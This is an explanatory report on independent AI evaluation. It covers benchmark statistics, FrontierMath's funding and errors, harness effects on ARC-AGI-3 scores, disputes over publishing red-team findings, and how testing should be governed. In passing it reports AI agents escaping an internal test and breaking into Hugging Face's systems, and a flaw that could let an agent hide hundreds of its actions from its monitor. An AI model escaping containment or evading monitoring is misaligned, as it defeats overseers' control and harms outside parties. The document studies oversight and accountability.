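A second private set is often small, because good items are expensive. Suppose a model answers 30 of 50 items correctly, a score of 60%. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary if the owner had drawn 50 other items of the same kind, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069

or about 7 percentage points. The model's score on a very large set of such items could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. If the model had scored 70% on the public items, the drop of 10 points might look like evidence of memorisation, but it could easily be chance. Halving the standard error would take 200 items.

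A small set of problems can still reveal a very large difference. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and none of ten recent ones, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Checking for faulty items can take fewer than one might expect. If 5% of a large set is faulty, the probability that a random sample of 60 contains at least one faulty item is

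1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95

Reviewers don't need a larger sample for a set of 10,000 items than for a set of 1,000. If two experts each spent four hours on every item in a sample of 60, at an assumed $150 an hour, the review would cost $72,000. A funder could make such a review a condition of paying for the test.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half of them, their chance of finding at least one falls to about 78%. Finding no faults in 60 items would suggest that fewer than 5% of all the items are faulty, but it could not rule out a few bad ones. If the reviewers found one fault, the share of faulty items could be well under 1% or as high as 9%.

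### Running a test can expose its questions

An evaluator normally tests a commercial model by sending questions to the developer's computers. The developer can record these questions, which may end up in the training data for a later model. Truong and colleagues point out that AI tests need stricter protection than school exams because a computer can store every question, while a student remembers only a few. MLCommons has this problem with its hidden AILuminate prompts.

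The developer does not receive the answer key this way, but it can hire experts or use a stronger model to solve the questions. Each test of a new model may also expose the questions to another company. Every major developer can have seen a previously unseen test set within a year of its launch, even if its owner has never published a question.

An evaluator can get developers to promise not to store the test questions, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that developers have kept that promise. It is safer to run the model on computers that the developer does not control. NIST plans to do this in its AITE programme, and any evaluator can do it with a model that is free to download.

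To protect its data, Epoch AI tested one such model, DeepSeek-V3.2, through the hosting company Fireworks instead of DeepSeek's own service. Fireworks's service produced so many errors that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems from FrontierMath's main set, which made the score less precise. Epoch also had to trust Fireworks with the questions.

### Who paid for FrontierMath and who could see it?

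Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark with problems by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%, far above earlier models. The public learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after this announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

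Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later described the arrangement. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI owned these problems and could see both them and their solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

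Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. *bruce's Shortform* notes that the 20 December version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support. Epoch did not explain then that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them.

Many of the mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's role when they wrote their problems. Epoch later acknowledged that its contract let it tell them an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so more consistently.

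In January 2025, a contractor drew attention to the arrangement in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and that developers benefit from uncontaminated tests. One reader advised Epoch to get the agreement in writing. Epoch also mentioned a separate set that OpenAI could not see, but that set did not exist yet. Elliot Glazer, who led the project, said Epoch could not vouch for the o3 score until it had tested the model on such a set. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1.

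There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* asked whether OpenAI could have used the problems to check a reward model, a program that grades another model's reasoning during training. A developer could also test several versions of a model and release the one that scored highest, much as companies did on Chatbot Arena. An agreement would have to forbid these uses too, and outsiders would still struggle to check whether the developer complied.

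Late disclosure made the problem worse because readers could not take OpenAI's access into account when they first saw the o3 score. The only thing Epoch might have lost by making a statement on the day of the launch was OpenAI's agreement to fund the work. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information.

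### What the held-out problems show

Epoch's remedy was a set of 50 problems that OpenAI would own, but for which it would receive only the questions and not the solutions. When Epoch tested GPT-5.4 in 2026, Epoch was withholding from OpenAI the solutions to 53 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate mathematics. It was also withholding both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the research-level tier.

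The scores below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Tier | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 18% of 28 problems | 50% of 20 problems |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

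Epoch found no evidence in GPT-5.2 Pro's results that the model had overfit, or become better at the problems OpenAI held than at similar new ones. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant for GPT-5.4 Pro.

These results are reassuring, but they don't rule out a moderate advantage. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points, so the data fit anything from a small disadvantage to an advantage of almost 25 points. In Tier 4, both models scored much higher on the problems that OpenAI had never received, most likely because those problems were easier. That difference in difficulty could hide a benefit from having the other problems.

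Comparing OpenAI's models with other companies' models would separate these explanations better. The same problems should be easy or hard for the other models, but their developers never received the solutions. If OpenAI's models scored 10 points higher on the problems it had access to than on the held-out ones, and rival models showed the same difference, the first group was probably easier. OpenAI's access would be a more plausible cause if the rivals showed no difference. Epoch could also have made the two groups comparable by choosing the held-out problems at random.

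### Errors in 42% of the problems

Keeping FrontierMath's answers private did not ensure that they were correct. When Epoch AI first released the benchmark, it estimated that about 7% of the problems had errors, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were right but had people check them before changing any scores.

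Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, were corrected or removed. The new version has 338 problems, 12 of them public.

If 42% of the original problems had errors, a random sample of six would have had a 96% chance of including at least one faulty problem. The difficulty was recognising the faults. If the 7% and 42% estimates counted the same kinds of error, the first review found only about one fault in six. FrontierMath problems take researchers hours or days to solve, so a reviewer can easily miss a wrong assumption or an ambiguous phrase.

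There was also a mistake in one of the ten sample problems that Epoch made public in 2025, and Epoch did not correct it until January 2026. Several models had given the right answer to the question as printed but were marked wrong because their answers did not match the answer key.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose after the June correction, but their rankings stayed similar. A company choosing between models would therefore have lost little by using the old results, but they would have been much more misleading for a government trying to judge how close AI was to expert mathematics, because the faulty problems made every model look weaker.

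Epoch kept the old results on a separate page and published a dated list of changes. A benchmark that uses hashes would need something similar, since every corrected item gets a new hash. Without an explanation of each change, outsiders could not tell an honest repair from an attempt to favour a particular model.

### Why the conditions of a test must be public

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. The figures in the table come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. Both runs used the benchmark's "semi-private" games, which the foundation does not publish.

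| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can carry forward | Notes that it chooses to keep | Its hidden reasoning, plus a condensed record of long conversations |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost | $26,000 | $19,000 |

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on how long the model reasoned. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard harness, it scored 34 points lower even at maximum effort.

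Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness was therefore 55 points instead of 92.

OpenAI had a reasonable objection to the standard harness. It argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that Sol did badly because the official test did not preserve its reasoning between steps. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. People who use OpenAI's models with these settings may get results closer to the higher score.

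The standard harness is still better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same tools. The Provider Adapter better shows what Astra can do with software suited to it, which matters to someone assessing how dangerous the model could be. A single score with no harness named would mislead at least one of these readers. ARC Prize could explain the difference without revealing any of the hidden games, so secrecy does not justify leaving such details out.

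Epoch also publishes many details of how it runs FrontierMath, including the full prompt, the software available to the model and the token limit for each problem. When it raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, it gave the benchmark a new version number and retested a selection of recent models. Readers could then see that an improvement might have come from the higher limit.

Evaluators also need to report technical failures. Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025 and gave it a score of 2%. Connection errors had affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked those as wrong. xAI had paid for the evaluation and provided computing credits. Epoch says it kept full editorial control, and it published both the poor score and the errors that may have lowered it.

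Outsiders still have to trust that these descriptions are accurate. A reviewer with access to the complete records could confirm the model version, count the failed attempts and recalculate the score. The reviewer would have to keep the questions secret, but could publish a statement of what they checked and any discrepancies they found.

### Tests that need no secret answers

Some tests avoid much of this problem because nobody knows the answers in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Epoch provides each problem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. There is no secret answer key for a developer to obtain, and outsiders can check a successful proof themselves.

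A mathematician still has to check that the Lean version matches the original problem. The supply of usable problems also shrinks, because later models can copy published proofs.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* presents another collection of unsolved problems. Epoch charges for access to the programs that check the answers, uses the fees to help fund new problems, and promises everyone access on the same terms. The fees provide income without giving one developer exclusive access, but researchers who cannot pay cannot use the programs.

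Such tests work only where a computer can check the answers, so they cannot replace the secret biological tests that experts have to mark.

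## Who decides which red-teaming findings are published?

Red-team findings are harder to publish safely than benchmark scores. A score reveals almost nothing about the benchmark's questions, so the owner can publish it and keep the questions secret. But if outside testers find that an AI agent can escape the software that monitors it, the public needs to know about the flaw, and a description detailed enough to prove it may also show an attacker how to use it. The tested company often has a large say in how much is released.

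### Why red-team reports are hard to publish

A red-team report may contain working attack instructions, unfixed faults, trade secrets and personal data. Transcripts of a company's internal agents, for example, can include employees' messages or customers' files.

An editor can usually delete names without weakening a finding. Details of an unfixed fault need to stay secret only until the developer repairs it. Under OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, outside hackers who report security flaws must keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorises their release. OpenAI aims to do this within 90 days, but the policy states no right for hackers to publish after that if they have heard nothing.

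Trade secrets cause the most arguments, because a secret can also be evidence of risk. For example, revealing what share of its agents' actions a company monitors might help a competitor, but it would also show how much bad behaviour could go unnoticed. A person familiar with past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to disputes and redactions.

### Redaction, delay and approval

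A right to redact lets a developer remove specified material, and a right to delay lets it postpone publication. In both cases, the evaluator still decides what to conclude. A right to approve is much stronger, because the developer can block the report until the evaluator changes its conclusions.

OpenAI had that stronger right when METR tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval". There is no public evidence that OpenAI changed a conclusion. But a communications team has a reason to protect the company's reputation, and readers cannot tell what an earlier draft contained.

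Requiring developers' approval for publication also lets them keep critical reports from the public. Suppose 20 of 100 assessments find a serious problem and developers block half of those 20. Readers then see 90 reports, 10 of them critical, and conclude that about 11% of assessments find serious problems, when the true figure is 20%. A public list of all assessments, including unpublished ones, would at least show that ten were missing.

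A broad right to redact can let a company withhold an entire finding. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so a right to remove "non-public information" could cover all of it. Limiting the right to working attack instructions or specific trade secrets would prevent this.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. METR took no payment for the work, according to CNBC.

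The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, Reuters reported. If they had stayed only two days, they would have had to rely on the incomplete set.

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the researchers also could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) The report would therefore have had serious gaps even if OpenAI had redacted nothing.

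OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood said they also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received.

They also admitted that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this concern had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Editorial control would not remove that pressure, since future access still depends on the developer. Changes in emphasis and tone can also make readers more or less alarmed without altering any facts. Publishing the developer's comments alongside the evaluators' responses, as some scientific journals do with peer reviews, would let readers judge the changes.

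In a separate review from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

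The summary came out on 22 October, 72 days after the review ended. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards by then, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. A delay of that length is easy to justify while a company repairs its systems, but hiding the redactions is harder to defend, because telling readers that OpenAI had removed a passage would not have helped an attacker.

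### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised, and what they asked for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that embedded evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

In October, however, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have changed in talks with some evaluators. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors, and one proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work.

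These accounts come from anonymous sources, but Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but they have a greater effect here because the evaluator's job is to tell the public about risks, which it may be unable to describe without using confidential information.

Anthropic told Reuters that the claim did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate and established a working relationship with it.

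Anthropic therefore confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new firm may well misunderstand a result or accidentally reveal a secret. But a right to comment on misunderstandings and a narrow right to redact secrets would address these problems without requiring Anthropic to approve the firm's conclusions.

OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The monitoring review that ended in August did not follow that practice.

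The White House accord that AI companies signed in September lists independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures but does not explain how these evaluations should work. For now, each evaluator has to negotiate its own terms.

### Anthropic pays Faculty directly

Faculty's work for Anthropic, announced on 18 September, will include red-teaming models, testing their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, which would let them follow a model's training, speak directly to staff and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

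Anthropic and Faculty's owner, Accenture, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly because the work is urgent, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The arrangement is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers, and Anthropic was discussing a role for METR that METR would fund itself.

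Anthropic said in its announcement that no standards yet existed for how embedded evaluators should report what they find. Reuters did not report whether Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm. If it does, Anthropic would both pay Faculty and approve Faculty's reports.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table lists the known terms of these agreements. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful actions.

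| Evaluator | Task and access | Payment from OpenAI | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff study for four months whether models try to undermine safeguards, using training data, checkpoints and interviews with approved employees | Not reported | Two reports, from which OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using checkpoints and monitoring records | METR takes no payment for its risk assessments | OpenAI has a general protocol, but METR's own terms are not reported |
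| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks, using selected tests, transcripts and a few models | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Transluce has editorial control, with two restrictions |
| Goodfire | Analyses models' internal workings during training | Not reported | Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

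ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones both describe all four agreements, but neither says whether OpenAI pays Apollo or Goodfire. The omission matters most for Goodfire, because part of its task is to help OpenAI debug its training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and been turned down.

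Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the clearest published terms. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

OpenAI receives Transluce's report before publication and may request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information", a category broad enough to cover most of what Transluce will see. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce does not say who makes the final decision.

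Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If the worst behaviour it finds is in that model, the committee will receive the full findings but the public will not. This weakens one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, had already drawn public conclusions about several companies' internal models, so a complete ban does not seem necessary.

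Apollo has stronger protection in one respect, since OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can still remove confidential evidence behind a finding. Apollo is then allowed to explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the pilot.

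A separate rule covers what OpenAI employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Checking a remark before publishing it is sensible, but Apollo may need OpenAI's records to do so. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate.

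### How limits on access affect what evaluators can publish

Whoever controls what an evaluator can learn also partly controls what it can publish. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

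Some employees may not risk such a conversation after the disputed dismissals at OpenAI in the autumn. Mikita Balesni, one of those dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a kind of check that Anthropic presents as one purpose of embedding evaluators.

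OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with embedded evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulties, security risks or trade secrets, but not because the information could look bad. Outsiders will find it hard to tell these motives apart, especially since the same document can contain both a trade secret and an embarrassing fact.

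Nightingale researchers warned that OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive report would still be useful if Apollo explained which missing evidence had prevented an answer. But OpenAI would mislead readers if it then described the assessment as having found no problem.

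### Do the agreements meet the evaluators' conditions?

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Faculty, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. The letter also set conditions on ownership, other business and payment. More than 100 researchers signed it at first, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the number later passed 200.

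Transluce's agreement meets some of these conditions. Transluce takes no fee and has editorial control, but the ban on publishing results about internal models and OpenAI's broad right to request redactions weaken that control. Its access is too limited to count as broad. An agreement with approval rights like those Anthropic reserves for new firms would clearly fail the condition on control of findings.

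Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to put in a contract. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details. OpenAI could respond to a critical first report by offering worse terms for the second, without breaking any promise. A contract that fixed the terms of both assessments in advance would protect Transluce better. It could guarantee a minimum level of access and leave room to expand it, since OpenAI might object that it needs to learn from the pilot first.

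### A report in layers

An evaluator could publish its own conclusions without revealing dangerous details by splitting its report in two. The public part would contain the conclusions, the methods, the evaluator's confidence in each finding, and the access that the developer granted or refused. A technical annex, restricted to a few authorised readers, would contain attack instructions, code and transcripts. The evaluator would give a reason for each major redaction, and an outside body would settle disputes.

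*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, with a plan for the recommendations it accepted.

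For OpenAI's monitoring review, for example, the public layer would state that an agent could have hidden hundreds of its actions, that OpenAI said it had fixed the fault, and that nobody outside the company had checked the fix. The annex would explain how to use the fault. A note might read "two paragraphs withheld until OpenAI repairs a security fault, with no effect on the conclusion". A different evaluator could later use the annex to test the repair and publish the result.

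The reasons for removing a passage need careful wording, because a precise description of what is missing could point attackers to the fault. A general category and the length of the passage would usually be enough. The evaluator should write this note. Otherwise, a developer could describe an embarrassing passage as a trade secret.

Each kind of material also needs its own time limit. METR published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. If OpenAI had delayed the whole report by 90 days, the report would have appeared on 24 September, after the release of the newer GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators should be able to publish their conclusions promptly, even if a developer needs more time to fix the faults they found. Attack instructions that no repair can make safe to publish may have to stay in the annex indefinitely.

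Most readers would still have to trust whoever had seen the annex. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can question OpenAI's managers but is not an outside body, because it belongs to the board of the foundation connected to the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that particularly serious disputes should eventually go to a government agency if the company's own oversight fails. Government specialists could handle secret material, although AISI has a financial link to OpenAI through the Alignment Project.

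Any such body would need a deadline and a default outcome if it misses that deadline. A reasonable default would be to publish the evaluator's conclusion and keep the disputed details in the annex. The developer would then gain nothing by prolonging the dispute, and its trade secrets would stay protected until the body decides.

Courts could still order the annex's disclosure. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over what he described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, ITPro reported. A company facing such lawsuits has a reason to keep damaging evidence out of written reports. Evaluators and developers should therefore agree in advance on who keeps the annex and how they would respond to a court order, so that a developer cannot later cite legal risk to block publication.

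## Who should govern shared tests and decide who may use them?

A funded testing programme still needs someone to decide which risks to test, who writes the tests, which evaluators qualify, who may see the models and test items, when to retire an item and who hears appeals. Each of these decisions can favour some parties over others. For example, a developer gains if testing concentrates on risks that its models handle well, and an established evaluator gains from entry rules that smaller rivals cannot meet.

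Kalkar and colleagues would divide most of these powers so that nobody both makes a rule and applies it.

| Decision | Who would make it |
|---|---|
| Which risks and uses need independent testing | Lawmakers |
| What an evaluation must include | A standards body |
| Who qualifies as an evaluator | An oversight body that does no testing itself |
| What information the evaluator may see | The evaluator proposes and the oversight body checks |
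| Appeals about access | An arbitrator with binding powers |
| Appeals about findings | Evaluators who took no part in the original test |

The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent for the access rules. Researchers who want data from a large online platform must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and the platform may offer other data that would serve the same purpose.

An access rule also has to cover whoever holds the information. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company for data about its own automated system and failed to give the state's auditors complete data on time. If a bank uses a developer's model to assess loans, someone evaluating the bank's system may likewise need information that only the developer has.

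Kalkar and colleagues leave open how often evaluators should revise or retire their methods. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a test that its owner reviews once a year could fall six releases behind. The owner may also want to keep selling an outdated test, while a company that scored poorly would want it retired. OpenAI, for example, may have been right to stop recommending SWE-Bench Pro, but it also stood to gain from doing so. An owner could avoid some of these disputes by publishing a rule in advance, such as retiring an item once every leading model solves it or a copy appears online.

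### Who should build each test?

In January 2025, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from Oxford's AI governance initiative, described four routes:

- A government institute writes the test itself. This protects secrets and keeps developers at a distance, but it is expensive and does little to help other evaluators grow.
- The institute hires outside experts to write the test with it. It gains rare knowledge and can still use classified material, but has to spend time coordinating the work.
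- A public body, foundation or developer pays an outside group to work alone. The group can experiment, but the funder has less control over quality.
- The developer writes the test. It has the expertise and can work cheaply, but has a conflict of interest.

The paper refers to nine criteria for choosing between these routes but numbers only eight. Four of these are about the risk and four are about the testing method. The paper's worked examples also consider how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the method is.

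To apply the criteria, Thurnherr and colleagues first rule out any candidate who lacks the necessary skills, money, clearance or model access. They then ask which of the remaining candidates would work fastest and which are independent enough, given how important the risk is. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body would notice a bad test, and how soon.

The table applies the eight numbered criteria to two cases. The biological test, one of the paper's examples, measures whether a model can give detailed instructions for making an advanced biological weapon. The reliability benchmark, which is not in the paper, measures whether a customer-service agent completes the same task correctly every time.

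| Criterion | Biological weapons test | Reliability benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Weapons specialists | People who know customer service |
| Secrecy | May need classified information | Needs none |
| Urgency | High if models are near the dangerous ability | Usually moderate |
| Importance of the builder's incentives | Very high, because an error could cost many lives | Lower, because most errors are small and reversible |
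| Access to the model | Extensive | The ordinary paid interface |
| Cost of building | High | Fairly low |
| Technical skill | Getting past safeguards, with methods adapted to each model | Writing tasks and automatic checks |
| Ease of verification | Low, because few people may see the test | High, because anyone can rerun a public test |

Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes should build the biological test themselves. The criteria allow a grant-funded university group, or even a developer, to build the reliability benchmark, because outsiders could rerun it and find mistakes. A developer could still choose tasks that suit its own models, so the university group is the better choice if it can work about as quickly.

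The same risk may call for different governance depending on how it is tested. For example, a human-uplift study could measure how much a model helps people understand biological methods that are already public. Such a study requires biologists but probably no classified information, so Thurnherr and colleagues recommend funding several outside groups and perhaps requiring developers to build tests that others can verify. They warn against overestimating how much biological testing needs a security clearance. A government that classified all of it would exclude capable evaluators for little benefit.

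The criteria can conflict, and they have no weights to show which matters most. Urgency might favour the developer, which can start tomorrow, while the importance of the risk favours a slower government institute. Thurnherr and colleagues say their framework is not detailed enough to settle every decision. Some of them worked at Apollo Research, SecureBio and AISI, which could benefit from more spending on outside or government tests. Their reasoning is sound for the two cases above, but someone without a stake in the result should apply it.

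### A consortium, a licensing body or a non-profit?

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes one candidate for that job, a consortium of developers and outside evaluators. The consortium would decide which evaluations matter most, delegate them to evaluators, accredit those evaluators and help produce standards. It would also coordinate the response when a test revealed a serious danger.

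The strongest argument for a consortium is that it would reduce duplicated work and gaps in coverage. A group of 20 developers, evaluators and regulators would need 190 separate relationships to deal with each other directly, but only 20 if they worked through a central coordinator. In September 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed only six outside organisations that evaluated large-scale risks from frontier models. Those working with the leading developers seemed to concentrate on extreme dangers such as loss of control and to neglect other widespread harms. A coordinator could spot such gaps and assign someone to fill them.

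The main risk is that developers would help govern the testing of their own products. They would know the most about the models and probably have the most money, so they could influence priorities even without a majority of votes. Voting rules can add to this influence. In the MLCommons consortium, for example, companies can vote but government bodies cannot.

A government licensing body can take away a bad evaluator's licence, and a law can require developers to use licensed evaluators and give them information. But the body would face the same political pressure and hiring problems as CAISI.

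A licensing body can also have a conflict of interest if it runs tests. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license the evaluators of frontier models. CAISI already tests models and has agreements with outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio. It would therefore license some of its own partners, and might find it awkward to reject an evaluator whose results contradicted its own. A separate licensing office would avoid much of this problem.

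An independent non-profit could pay higher salaries than a government agency and survive a change of government. An AI accreditor could work like ABET, a non-profit that uses published criteria, expert reviewers, periodic reassessment and formal appeals to accredit American engineering and computing degrees.

The main weakness of a non-profit is that developers can ignore it unless a law or a large customer requires its approval. It might also draw its staff and donors from the small group of people who already evaluate AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and views about which AI risks matter. An accreditor from the same circles might approve people who share its views.

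These bodies could share the work. A legislature could require developers to use accredited evaluators and appoint a non-profit to accredit them. A public agency could replace the non-profit if it did the job badly. A consortium could still share methods and point out neglected risks without deciding which evaluators qualify.

### What the new American laws do

Lawmakers have mostly chosen public agencies. The table shows the status of four measures.

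| Measure | Status | What the public agency does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since 9 September 2026 | Designates expert evaluators under rules due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | Runs a public register of AI auditors, due by 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | Approves up to five evaluators for a pilot |
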